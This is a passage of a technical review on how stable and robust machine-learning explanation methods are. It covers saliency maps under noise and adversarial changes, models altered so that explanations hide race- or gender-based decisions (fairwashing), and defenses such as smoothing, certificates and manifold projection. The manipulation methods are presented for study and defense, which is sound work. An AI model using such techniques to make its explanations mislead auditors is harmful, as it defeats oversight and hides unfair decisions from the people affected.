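Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report the rank correlation on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship, and the table converts it back to the usual scale. They describe LIME's ranking of features as comparatively well preserved, with a score of 0.58, but this is a weak correlation of 0.16 on the usual scale.

Grad-CAM was the most stable method on all three image collections in the study, but its low resolution gives it an advantage. In a typical network, its map starts as a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the image, so a shift of 20 pixels is smaller than one cell.

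The researchers also conclude that rotations and shifts destabilize explanations more than noise and brightness do. However, they compared the maps pixel by pixel without rotating or shifting them back. If a dog moves 20 pixels to the right, a correct map should move with it, but they would have measured that movement as instability. The gap in their combined score was also small, at 0.50 against 0.56.

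The results for the other two collections, CIFAR-10 and COCO, deserve little weight. Fewer than 1% of predictions survived the shift, the brightening or the compression. For COCO, the researchers also replaced each network's final layer to fit 80 new classes without fine-tuning the network, so the explanations describe predictions that mean little. The published survival rates conflict too, since the average for ImageNet is 63% but the highest rates listed for the five changes average only about 41%. The large differences between methods on ImageNet are probably real, but the smaller ones are unreliable.

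### Three chest X-ray models that swap places

Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that describing a model as having stable explanations, as researchers sometimes do, means little without naming the explanation method. Their position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML.

Researchers trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. Each scored above 0.99 on AUC, a measure of how well a model separates classes, where 1 is perfect. They saved each network twice, once after training only its new upper layers and again after fine-tuning more of it. They compared the two versions' explanation maps for 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly in both versions.

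The main measure was overlap, the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that either highlights. Another measure was Pearson's correlation between the scores in the two maps. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are variants of Grad-CAM.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
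| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 ranks first under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 ranks second. Only these two networks swap places under Grad-CAM++, and ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal.

The correlations support a stronger conclusion than the paper draws, namely that the ranking of networks by stability depends on the similarity measure as well as the explanation method. Measured by correlation, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both methods, and the ranking under LayerCAM is the exact reverse of the one given by overlap. One possible reason is that overlap tends to be higher for broad maps. Two unrelated maps have an expected overlap of about 0.67 if each highlights 80% of the image,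 and about 0.33 if each highlights half.

Elangovan and Ting also reply to three objections:

- **One well-chosen method is enough.** They answer that no accepted rule exists for matching a method to a network.
- **Only accurate predictions matter.** They answer that explanations which shift while predictions stay correct can undermine doctors' trust.
- **Different methods measure different things, so disagreement is normal.** They agree, and say this is why a claim of stability must name its method.

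The paper recommends that stability studies report at least two explanation methods and that regulators record which method a medical device uses. It also recommends DenseNet201 where explanations are critical, because its overlap differed by only 1.3% between the two methods. The evidence for that advice is too limited, since it comes from two closely related methods and one dataset. Fine-tuning also changed the networks and improved their AUC, so some of the changes in the maps may correctly reflect what the networks learned.

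### Stable does not mean faithful

The fixed scores in the max example, (0.3, 0.7), are perfectly stable. A program could pick them at random once and return them for every input and every model. Yeh and colleagues point out that such a constant explanation gets the best possible max-sensitivity, so they pair it with a measure of faithfulness called infidelity:

INFD(x) = E[(I · e(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

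Here, I is a random change to the input. Multiplying I by the scores gives the change in output that the explanation predicts, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction.

The result depends on the size of the changes. At (1.00, 0.99), if the change I lowers x₁ by 0.005, the output of max(x₁, x₂) falls by 0.005, exactly as the gradient predicts, while the fixed scores predict a fall of 0.0015. If I lowers x₁ by 0.5, the output falls by only 0.01, because x₂ becomes the maximum. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.5 and the fixed scores predict 0.15, so the fixed scores are closer even though they are meaningless as an explanation. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the real tension is between describing the model at one point and describing it across a neighborhood, and that stability and faithfulness are not strictly opposed.

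This helps explain why smoothing can reduce both max-sensitivity and infidelity. On MNIST, Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, where they multiplied the scores by the input, max-sensitivity fell by about half, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) got a less favorable result in *Rethinking Robustness*, where SmoothGrad was the second most stable method tested but the least faithful. Their measure of faithfulness probably contributed to that low ranking. It adds up the scores of a set of pixels and compares the total with the fall in output when those pixels are replaced. This suits integrated gradients and gradient times input, which give scores in units of output, but SmoothGrad's averaged gradients are not in those units.

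### Attempts to redefine stability

Kiourti and colleagues also propose a new definition of stability. They argue that a test should compare explanations only for inputs to which the model gives similar outputs, meaning that the score for the predicted class differs by at most δ. For each image, they train a small generative network to produce such neighbors, then average how much the explanation changes. This measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for well-trained and poorly trained models, whereas an older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for a good CIFAR-10 model and fourth for a bad one.

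A consistent ranking is useful but may still be wrong. The study's examples use a δ of 5, which is loose. If the other class scores stay the same, a change of 5 multiplies the odds of the predicted class by about 148. Even a tight limit would not solve the problem in the max example, where the output changes by only 0.01 but a different feature now controls it. A faithful explanation should change when the cause of the output changes, even if the output stays similar.

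Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, broaden the idea to four axioms. A reliable explanation should change little when:

- the input changes slightly;
- two features carry the same information, such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit;
- an update changes the model slightly;
- the data shift mildly, for example over time.

Sengupta and colleagues turn the average change in the explanation, Δ, into a score of 1 / (1 + Δ), so an explanation that never changes gets a score of 1. Their axioms cover more of the changes that happen in practice than noise alone, and they say that the score should complement tests of faithfulness, not replace them. On its own, it has the same weakness as max-sensitivity, because an explanation that gives the same output for every input satisfies all four axioms.

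Sengupta and colleagues' own results include a realistic version of this problem. Measures such as mutual information, which captures how strongly a feature is related to the model's output across a whole dataset, were among the highest scorers. Such a measure is steady partly because it doesn't describe individual predictions. They therefore treat it as a reference point, not as an explanation.

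Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the right amount of stability depends on the explanation's purpose. Suppose a classifier relies on both the object and patches of background noise, and the patches that matter differ from image to image. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see the noise, even if it makes the explanation unstable. Someone using the classifier to learn about the objects needs to see the features it relies on across images, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

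## Adversarial changes to the input

Noise, rotation and retraining change an explanation by accident. A test of adversarial robustness looks for the worst case instead. The tester searches for the small change to the input that distorts the explanation most. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, set this out as a constrained problem:

maximize D(e(x), e(x + δ))

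subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i, and the same predicted class for x and x + δ

Here e(x) is the explanation of input x, δ is the change, and D measures how different two explanations are, for example by counting how many of the k highest-scoring pixels drop out of the top k. The limit ε keeps the change too small to notice. The condition on the class rules out changes that also change the classifier's prediction.

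If the search finds a change that severely distorts the map, the map isn't robust for that input. A failed search doesn't prove that the map is robust, because a better search might still find such a change.

### Scrambled maps

Ghorbani and colleagues tested three explanation methods (the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT) on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, labeled correctly. As a control, they added random noise by moving every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount. With a change of 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, less than 30% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important stayed in the top 1,000 on average, whichever method they used. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 2%, so the maps were still related, and their overall shape changed little.

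Changes of the same size found by search reduced both the top-1,000 overlap and the rank correlation far more. The researchers searched for changes that would lower the scores of the top pixels, and for changes that would move the map's center of mass as far as possible. Both approaches reduced these measures about equally, but moving the center changed the maps most visibly. The researchers also tried to raise the scores in a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, this moved the highlights to a cloud above the truck, and the network still labeled the picture "trailer truck".

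Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to distort. One likely reason is that it averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and a small change to the input hardly moves the part of the path near the baseline.

Explanations that point to training examples have the same weakness. Ghorbani and colleagues tested influence functions on 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers. After an adversarial change of size 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. Random changes had much less effect here, lowering the rank correlation only to about 0.8.

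### Maps steered to a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set the harder goal of changing an image so that it produced a map they had chosen in advance. In one example, the map spells out "this explanation was manipulated".

The researchers tested six explanation methods on VGG-16: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, a form of backpropagation that multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns. For each method, they ran 100 tests with randomly chosen pairs of ImageNet photographs. They used the explanation map of one photograph as the target and searched for a small change to the other photograph that would reproduce it. For instance, a photograph of a dog had to produce the map of a cat photograph. With all six methods, the new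 maps closely resembled their targets.

Every image kept its predicted class, and the class probabilities typically changed by only about 0.001, so someone who monitored only the predictions would notice nothing. This condition is stricter than the one Ghorbani and colleagues imposed, because the network's confidence also had to stay the same. The gradient gave comparable results on three other networks.

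Two of these results qualify earlier findings. Integrated gradients was the most resistant method in the comparison by Ghorbani and colleagues, but here its maps followed the target like those of the other methods, so its advantage was only relative. Guided backpropagation's maps were easy to manipulate once the search targeted the map itself, although they had barely changed when Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda to fool the classifier.

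### Why a small change can swing the gradient

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the network's output. Inputs that get the same score form a surface, like points of equal height along a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to this surface. A change that preserves the output moves the input along the surface, so the gradient's direction can change only where the surface bends. Where it bends sharply, a tiny change to the input is enough to turn the gradient substantially.

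In a model with a single unit, f = g(w · x), the surfaces of equal output are flat and the gradient always lies along w. Ghorbani and colleagues use this model to show that small changes to the input can greatly change the size of the scores. But their experiments compare each feature's share of the total score, and those shares stay the same in this model. The ranking of the features can change only in a model whose surfaces of equal output are curved.

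The function max(x₁, x₂) from the previous section is one. It equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so a small ReLU network can compute it. The points (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) both give an output of 1, but the surface turns a right-angled corner between them. A rounded version of the ReLU, called softplus, smooths the corner:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

Softplus gets closer to the ReLU as β increases. The last column of the table gives the distance between the two gradients after each is scaled to length 1.

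| β | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.01 |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.10 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.84 |
| Infinite (ReLU) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general limit for networks that use softplus:

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

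The terms are as follows:

- n is the gradient scaled to a length of 1, so the left side is how much the explanation changes.
- p and p₀ are two nearby inputs with the same output.
- d(p, p₀) is the distance between them along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line. In the max example, the straight line is 0.014 long and the path around the ReLU's corner is 0.02.
- λ is the sharpest curvature of the surface anywhere nearby.
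- C depends on the network's weights and on how small the gradient can get. Large weights or a nearly flat output make it larger.

In the max example, C is about 0.71. With β = 10 and a distance of 0.014, the limit is 0.10, the same as the change in the table.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, and it covers the gradient but not the other five methods. For an ordinary ReLU network, β is infinite, so there is no finite limit. Dombrowski and colleagues suspect that similar results hold for methods such as LRP, because these methods behaved much the same in their experiments.

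The effect of a small change can also grow with the number of features. If every feature moves by ε in whichever direction raises w · x, then w · x rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For d equal weights that form a vector of length 1, that sum is √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values and 388 for a photograph with 150,528. Ghorbani and colleagues found that maps for CIFAR-10 were harder to distort than maps for ImageNet, although they used a different network for each dataset.

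### Is the map wrong or the network fragile?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the network is fragile, and that their results don't show the explanation methods are broken. As in the max example, the gradient changes because the model responds differently at the new point, so each map is correct for its own image.

This argument holds for the gradient but not for every method whose maps Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated. Guided backpropagation doesn't compute a true gradient, as its inventors acknowledged, so its new map doesn't accurately measure the network's sensitivity at the new point.

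The argument also doesn't help the person reading the map much. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a doctor who uses a map in a clinical decision expects it to be robust. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves describe two pathology images that look identical and are both correctly labeled malignant, but whose maps highlight different places. A doctor who used the map to decide where to take a biopsy could choose the wrong site even though the network, the diagnosis and the gradient were all correct.

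Much of this disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is which tiny changes to this image would affect the score, and its answer does change when the image changes. The second is which part of the picture made the network answer "dog", and its answer probably changes much less, since the picture and the probabilities are almost the same as before. Most people read a saliency map as an answer to the second question. The network's curvature causes the large change in the map, but the mistake is using a gradient at one point to answer a question about whole regions.

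### Vision-language and audio models

The early tests used image classifiers that are now old. Two studies from 2026 tested newer kinds of model, and both report that explanations can change while predictions stay the same, though their conclusions are stronger than their evidence supports.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an image by comparing a summary of the whole image with the text of each possible label, while its explanation map compares each patch of the image with the text. The researchers searched for changes to the image that would move the map toward an irrelevant region, such as the ground behind a bench. Across three versions of CLIP and three image collections, no class probability changed by more than 0.004 on average.

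They measured the overlap of the top patches with the Jaccard index.

| Images | Overlap of top patches, across three versions of CLIP |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| MS-COCO | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Flickr30k | 0.73 to 0.87 |

The overlap scores make these shifts look larger than they are. When two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.87 means that they share 93% of their patches, and an overlap of 0.45, the strongest case here, means that they still share 62%. It is also unclear how much of the shift came from the search, because there is no comparison with random noise of the same size. In the experiments on SqueezeNet, random noise alone replaced over 70% of the top pixels.

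In one check, Babadi and Karimipour removed the main part of the search that targets the map. By their own measure, the map then moved more than it did with the full search (an overlap of 0.72 compared with 0.79), although they report that it hardly moved. The changes carried over only partly to other versions of CLIP, where the overlap was 0.59 to 0.86, compared with 0.44 to 0.58 on the version used in the search.

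CLIP's design may explain why it is so easy to change either the prediction or the map without changing the other. The prediction comes from the summary of the whole image, while the map comes from the patches. This is a reason to doubt that the patch map explained the prediction in the first place.

In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) tested Grad-CAM and LRP explanations for three detectors of AI-generated music on 100 recordings. In audio, the change has to be inaudible. Loud sounds hide quieter ones at nearby frequencies, so the researchers penalized only the part of the change loud enough to hear. On PESQ, a software measure of sound quality with a maximum of 4.5, the altered recordings had median scores between 3.77 and 4.43. Recordings altered by a standard search that ignored hearing scored about 2.8. A listening test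 would be stronger evidence than these computed scores.

To compare the detectors, Kitłowski and colleagues gave each altered recording a fragility score:

fragility = (1 − (C + T) / 2) · Q, or zero if the predicted class changed

C is the cosine similarity between the maps before and after the change, T is the overlap of their top 10% (or top-10) scores, and Q is the sound quality from 0 to 1. They ranked the detectors by this score but did not publish how much the maps changed, so the ranking shows which detector was easier to manipulate but not whether the effect was large. A detector can also rank as more fragile because the changes to its recordings sounded better.

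By this ranking, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer was the most fragile detector and SpecTTTra the least. Kitłowski and colleagues conclude that models based on attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of the input to each other, are easier to manipulate than convolutional ones. But SpecTTTra is also based on attention, so the ranking doesn't support a general rule. The results show more convincingly that dense rock and electronic tracks were easier to manipulate than classical and acoustic recordings with silences, which have fewer loud sounds to hide a change.

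### What counts as robust

All of these tests keep the prediction fixed and move the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on explanations and defenses against them, distinguish this from two other aims:

| Prediction | Explanation | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Changes | Draws attention away from the evidence the model used |
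| Changes | Stays the same | Hides that someone has tampered with the input |
| Changes | Changes | Supplies a false prediction with a map to match |

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) tests an attack designed to alter an input so that it receives a chosen wrong label while its explanation still matches the one for the original class. On electrocardiograms, the attack produced the chosen label in 95.1% of cases for one of the tested systems. A familiar-looking explanation is therefore poor evidence that the prediction is correct.

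Noppel and Wressnegger organize definitions of robustness into a hierarchy. Each definition specifies which pairs of inputs to compare and how much their explanations may differ. The pairs can be inputs within a distance δ of each other, inputs with the same predicted class, or inputs that meet both conditions. A definition can require the explanations to be identical, to differ by at most a fixed amount, or to differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs.

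Some definitions of robustness imply others. If explanations differ by at most K times the distance between their inputs, then explanations of inputs within a distance δ of each other differ by at most Kδ. The reverse doesn't hold, because an explanation can change by a bounded amount and still jump, as the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) does. Other definitions are too strict to be useful, such as requiring the same explanation for every input in a class. Researchers have used the term "attributional robustness" for several different definitions, so two methods described as having it may have passed different tests.

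The hierarchy also shows that a defense against one attack can help another. If a defender requires nearby inputs to have similar explanations only when the class stays the same, attacks that change both the class and the explanation remain possible. Requiring similar explanations for all nearby inputs addresses those attacks, but it helps an attacker who wants to change the class without changing the explanation. The defender could instead require the explanation to change whenever the class does, but that would help an attacker who wants to change both. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that the right definition depends on which attack the defender expects, and that there may be no single definition that suits every attack.

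### Smoothing and robust training

Dombrowski and colleagues propose a simple defense based on the curvature argument, called β-smoothing. It keeps the classifier's ReLUs for predictions but replaces them with softplus when computing the explanation. A β of about 1 worked well. On manipulated images, lowering β brought back a map close to the original for all six methods.

A fairer test lets the search take the defense into account. In 100 such tests per method, the smoothed maps generally ended up less like the target than unsmoothed ones, and the changes to the images were about as visible or slightly more so. SmoothGrad protected the maps about as well as β-smoothing, but it needs a separate pass through the network for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50, while β-smoothing needs only one. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a network with one layer, β-smoothing equals SmoothGrad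 with infinitely many copies and a particular kind of noise.

As with SmoothGrad, the drawback is that the map describes a smoothed function instead of the real model. Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that gradient maps start to resemble those from guided backpropagation and LRP as β falls. Guided backpropagation is largely insensitive to a network's later layers, so smoothed maps should go through a randomization test before anyone relies on them.

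Developers can also train the network to have less curvature, and Noppel and Wressnegger describe several ways to do this. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowers the constant C in the curvature limit. Other methods penalize curvature directly using the network's second derivatives, which take a lot of computation.

Adversarial training searches for damaging changes to the input during training and teaches the network to resist them. This is especially slow for explanations, because the explanation is often already a gradient and the search has to differentiate it again. ATEX, one method in the review, uses a faster approximation, which is possible because the changes that affect the explanation most tend to be at right angles to those that affect the prediction. This is also part of the reason an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues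 had examined the angle between these two kinds of change in 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

Even if no search finds an input change that alters a network's explanation map, the map may still highlight the wrong region. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) therefore also trains the network to produce maps that match regions people have marked as relevant. Noppel and Wressnegger warn that training a network toward a desired explanation resembles the techniques for manipulating a model. The network might learn to produce the right map without using the right evidence.

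### Certificates

Smoothing and training make manipulation harder, but a stronger search may still get through. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can succeed. Earlier certificates for explanations gave one number per image, such as a minimum overlap between the top-scoring pixels before and after any small change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced a guarantee for each pixel, which works with any attribution method:

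1. Add random noise to the image many times and compute a map for each noisy copy.
2. In each map, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if it gets the same mark in more than a share τ of the maps, allowing for sampling error. Otherwise, give no guarantee for it.

The guarantee holds for every change whose length, the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values, is below

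R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(τ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability τ. Anani and colleagues used σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which gives R = 0.15 · 0.674, or about 0.10. The guarantee applies to the combined marks from all the noisy copies, not to the original map, and each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. When they computed the maps at the input-pixel level, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels and LRP came second. The gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients had almost none. They attribute this to the methods' dependence on the size of the input values, but that can't be the whole reason, since the plain gradient doesn't multiply by the input.

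The result for integrated gradients seems to contradict Ghorbani and colleagues, who found that method the hardest to distort. But they compared it only with the gradient and DeepLIFT, and even random noise disrupted its top pixels. Certification is also a much stricter test, because the noise has a standard deviation of about 38 on a scale of 0 to 255 and a pixel must keep its mark in most of the noisy copies. A pixel can fail this test even if an attacker would find it hard to change its mark.

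The guarantee covers only very small changes, despite the large amount of noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 allows about 650 of a photograph's 150,528 values to change by one brightness level out of 255. Ghorbani and colleagues tested changes of 8 levels in every value, which have a length of about 12, more than 100 times the radius. Anani and colleagues also tried radii up to 0.22, at which most methods received fewer certificates.

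Certificates also take a lot of computation. Each image needed 100 maps, and each RISE map used 6,000 masked copies of the image, so RISE required 600,000 runs of the network per image. With τ raised to 0.95, no method produced any certificates, because 100 maps were too few to establish such a high share.

A certified map can still be useless. When Anani and colleagues computed maps at the last spatial layer of convolutional networks, the gradient and guided backpropagation received the most certificates, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. To detect this, the researchers arranged four photographs of different classes in a square and checked whether the certified pixels fell on the right one. The grid patterns did no better than chance. LRP, RISE and occlusion, which slides a patch over the image and measures the effect, were nearly perfect when only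 the top 10% of pixels counted as important.

This check matters most for LRP. In the convolutional layers, Anani and colleagues used a version that passes back only positive contributions, a kind of rule that Sixt and colleagues found to be insensitive to later layers. Such a map might be stable because much of the network doesn't affect it. However, LRP's success on the four-photograph test is evidence that it distinguishes between classes, at least when they appear in different places.

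The pixel certificates also hold whether or not the prediction changes. They therefore offer no protection against a small change that alters the label and leaves the map alone. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, address that attack for text classifiers that work by voting. These classifiers show a base model many random subsets of the words in a text, and the label with the most votes wins. A word's score is

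(1/d) · (share of the subsets containing the word that vote for the winning label)

where d is the number of words. Suppose a text has 100 words, each subset contains 20 of them, and 60% of the subsets vote "positive". An attacker changes one word so that every subset containing it votes "negative". That word is in 20% of the subsets. If the other 80% still split 60 to 40, "negative" gets 20 + 32 = 52% of the vote and wins. The altered word now has a "negative" share of 100%, while a typical unaltered word has about 52%. The attacker can change votes only in subsets that contain an altered word, so the change that flips the label tends to expose the word responsible.

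Wang and Jia turn this into a guarantee. If an attacker changes at most T words and the label flips, at least a certain number of the altered words must appear among the highest-scoring ones. The guaranteed share rises when the explanation lists more words and falls when the attacker can change more of them. In their tests on film reviews altered by an attack, deleting the 10% of words that their method scored highest changed the label in 98% of cases, compared with 84.5% when the words were ranked by Shapley values. The comparison favors their method somewhat because, to save time, they computed the Shapley values for the base model rather than the voting classifier.

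The scores reuse votes the classifier has already collected, so explaining and certifying a text adds less than half a second, although the certificates used 10,000 subsets per text. The guarantee applies only to classifiers of this kind and does not limit how much the scores can change when the label stays the same.

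## When the model itself has been altered

The searches in the previous section changed only the input. A developer can also alter the model so that its explanations look acceptable while its decisions stay almost the same. Researchers call this fairwashing when the explanations hide unfair decisions. Such alterations are possible because two models can give the same outputs on all realistic data and still have different explanations.

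### Same outputs, different explanations

Suppose a model with three features computes

f = 0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₂

and x₃ = 0.4·x₂ in all real data, as it would if x₃ were the same measurement in another unit. The expression 10·(0.4·x₂ − x₃) is then always zero, so adding it to the model changes no output. The altered model is

f′ = 0.9·x₁ + 4.1·x₂ − 10·x₃

The table compares explanations of the two models at (1, 1, 0.4), where both output 1. The Shapley values are calculated assuming that every feature has a mean of zero and that x₁ is independent of the other two.

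| Explanation | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 4.1, −10) |
| Shapley value, missing features filled in independently | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 4.1, −4) |
| Shapley value, missing features filled in realistically | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Gradient projected onto the data manifold | (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) | (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) |

x₁ has the largest gradient by size in the original model and the smallest in the altered one. The gradients are correct for both models. If x₂ rose by 1 while x₃ stayed the same, the altered model's output would rise by 4.1, but no real record changes that way. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the alteration either, because the Shapley values add up to 1 for both models.

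The second model could also arise without dishonesty. Training fits a model's outputs on real data, where both sets of weights are equally good, so a developer can end up with either by chance.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that the problem is general. They assume that the data lie on a thin manifold, with far fewer dimensions, d, than there are input features, D. For any classifier whose gradient is bounded and any target explanation t, there is then another classifier that gives the same output everywhere on the manifold and whose explanation e satisfies

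(1/D) · Σᵢ (eᵢ(x) − tᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D

with scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The two classifiers must match in the d directions in which real data vary, but their slopes in the other D − d directions can differ freely. In the example above, only one direction is free, and the gradient for x₁ stays at 0.9. If images of 784 pixels varied in only 20 independent ways, 764 directions would be free and the average squared error would be at most 0.026. The theorem covers the gradient, gradient times input and the ε-rule version of LRP.

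This limit is less informative for mostly empty maps. If the target gives 2% of the pixels a score of 0.5 and the rest zero, even a blank map has an average squared error of only 0.005. The experiments are therefore better evidence. Anders and colleagues altered classifiers for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 to make every map show the number 42. The maps had an SSIM of about 0.8 with the target, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. One altered model changed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients maps together.

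Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, aimed to change the saliency maps of ImageNet classifiers without hurting their predictions. Grad-CAM, LRP and the gradient gave misleading maps for the altered models across the validation set, while the models lost about 1% to 2% in accuracy. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested whether LIME and SHAP would expose models that decided solely by race or gender. On three tabular datasets, altered versions of those models got harmless-looking explanations.

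An auditor who sees only a harmless-looking explanation therefore can't conclude that the model is fair. Choosing a method that passed a sanity check doesn't solve this, since Grad-CAM passed the 2018 randomization tests. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also describes a theoretical result that, for some datasets and models, explanation methods satisfying certain natural axioms can't distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. A suspicious explanation doesn't prove unfairness either, because training can leave a large score on a feature that hardly affects real decisions.

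### Projecting explanations onto the data manifold

The repair that Anders and colleagues propose keeps only the part of an explanation that lies along the data manifold. In the example, real data never vary in the direction n = (0, 0.4, −1), so projection removes the part of the gradient g that points that way:

g − [(g · n) / (n · n)] · n

For the original model, g · n is 0.04 and n · n is 1.16, which gives a projected gradient of (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) after rounding. For the altered model, g · n is 11.64, but the projected gradient is the same, as it is for any two models that agree on the manifold.

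Nobody knows the exact manifold for real images. For MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the researchers estimated it around each image by fitting a flat surface to the image and its nearest neighbors in the training set. The CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for this, so the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Training took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

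The projected maps of the original and altered models looked alike. The researchers also altered models specifically to change the projected maps, but those maps moved much less toward the target than ordinary maps had. They left larger images, such as ImageNet photographs, to future work because estimating the data manifold for them is difficult and takes a lot of computation. If the estimate is wrong, some of the arbitrary part of the gradient stays in the map.

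Projection also gives x₃ a small score, although the original model never uses it. The projected gradient describes how the output varies across real data, so it can't show which of two redundant features the model uses. An explanation based only on current data can therefore miss how the model would behave if the data changed. If x₃ became 0.5·x₂ instead of 0.4·x₂, the original model would behave as before, but the altered model's output would be lower by x₂.

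### Checking explanations against real records

Another approach avoids artificial inputs altogether. AXE, which *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduced, scores an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output:

1. Take the n features with the largest scores in a record's explanation.
2. Find the k real records that are most similar to it on those features alone.
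3. Use the model's outputs for those neighbors to predict its output for the record.

The AXE score is the share of records for which the prediction is right. In one example, the data form four clusters, centered on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is positive. If an explanation for the point (2, 2) ranks x₁ first, the neighbors all have an output of 1, so the prediction is right. If it ranks x₂ first, the neighbors come from both upper clusters, half with an output of 1 and half with 0, and the explanation scores about 0.5.

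*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tests AXE, which scores explanations, on ten altered models. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions.) Each model decided by race or gender alone, but its developers had altered it to mislead LIME or SHAP. The data were German credit applications, COMPAS records of criminal defendants, and crime statistics for US communities. AXE gave scores of 0.955 to 1.000 to explanations that named the right feature and 0.680 to 0.765 to misleading ones, so it detected the misleading explanations in all ten cases.

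Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with two older measures that add random noise to some features and record how much the output changes. The first adds noise to the features that the explanation ranks as important, and it failed in three of the ten cases. The second adds noise to the features ranked as unimportant, and it failed in seven. This test was lenient, because the right explanation had to score better than only the misleading ones. If it must also score better than explanations that name other, unused features, the first measure fails in six cases, while AXE still succeeds in all ten.

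The older measures fail for much the same reason as LIME and SHAP. LIME fits its scores to artificial neighbors, and these measures then test the scores on similar neighbors. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* points out that if a model behaves harmlessly on artificial inputs, both the explanation and the check can be wrong. Infidelity and the deletion test also run the model on artificial inputs, so the same concern applies to them.

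AXE had a perfect record because the test was easy. The researchers built the competing explanations by hand, with one dominant feature in each, and every model used only one feature. A model in which race has a modest weight among many features would be harder to detect.

An AXE score should also be compared with a baseline. Slack and colleagues report that 69% of the credit applicants are men, so for a model that decides by gender, always guessing the more common output would score about 0.69, roughly the same as the misleading explanations. AXE can't distinguish between redundant features. In the earlier example, x₂ and x₃ select the same neighbors, so explanations that name either one get the same score. If another feature closely tracks race, AXE can't show which of the two the model uses.

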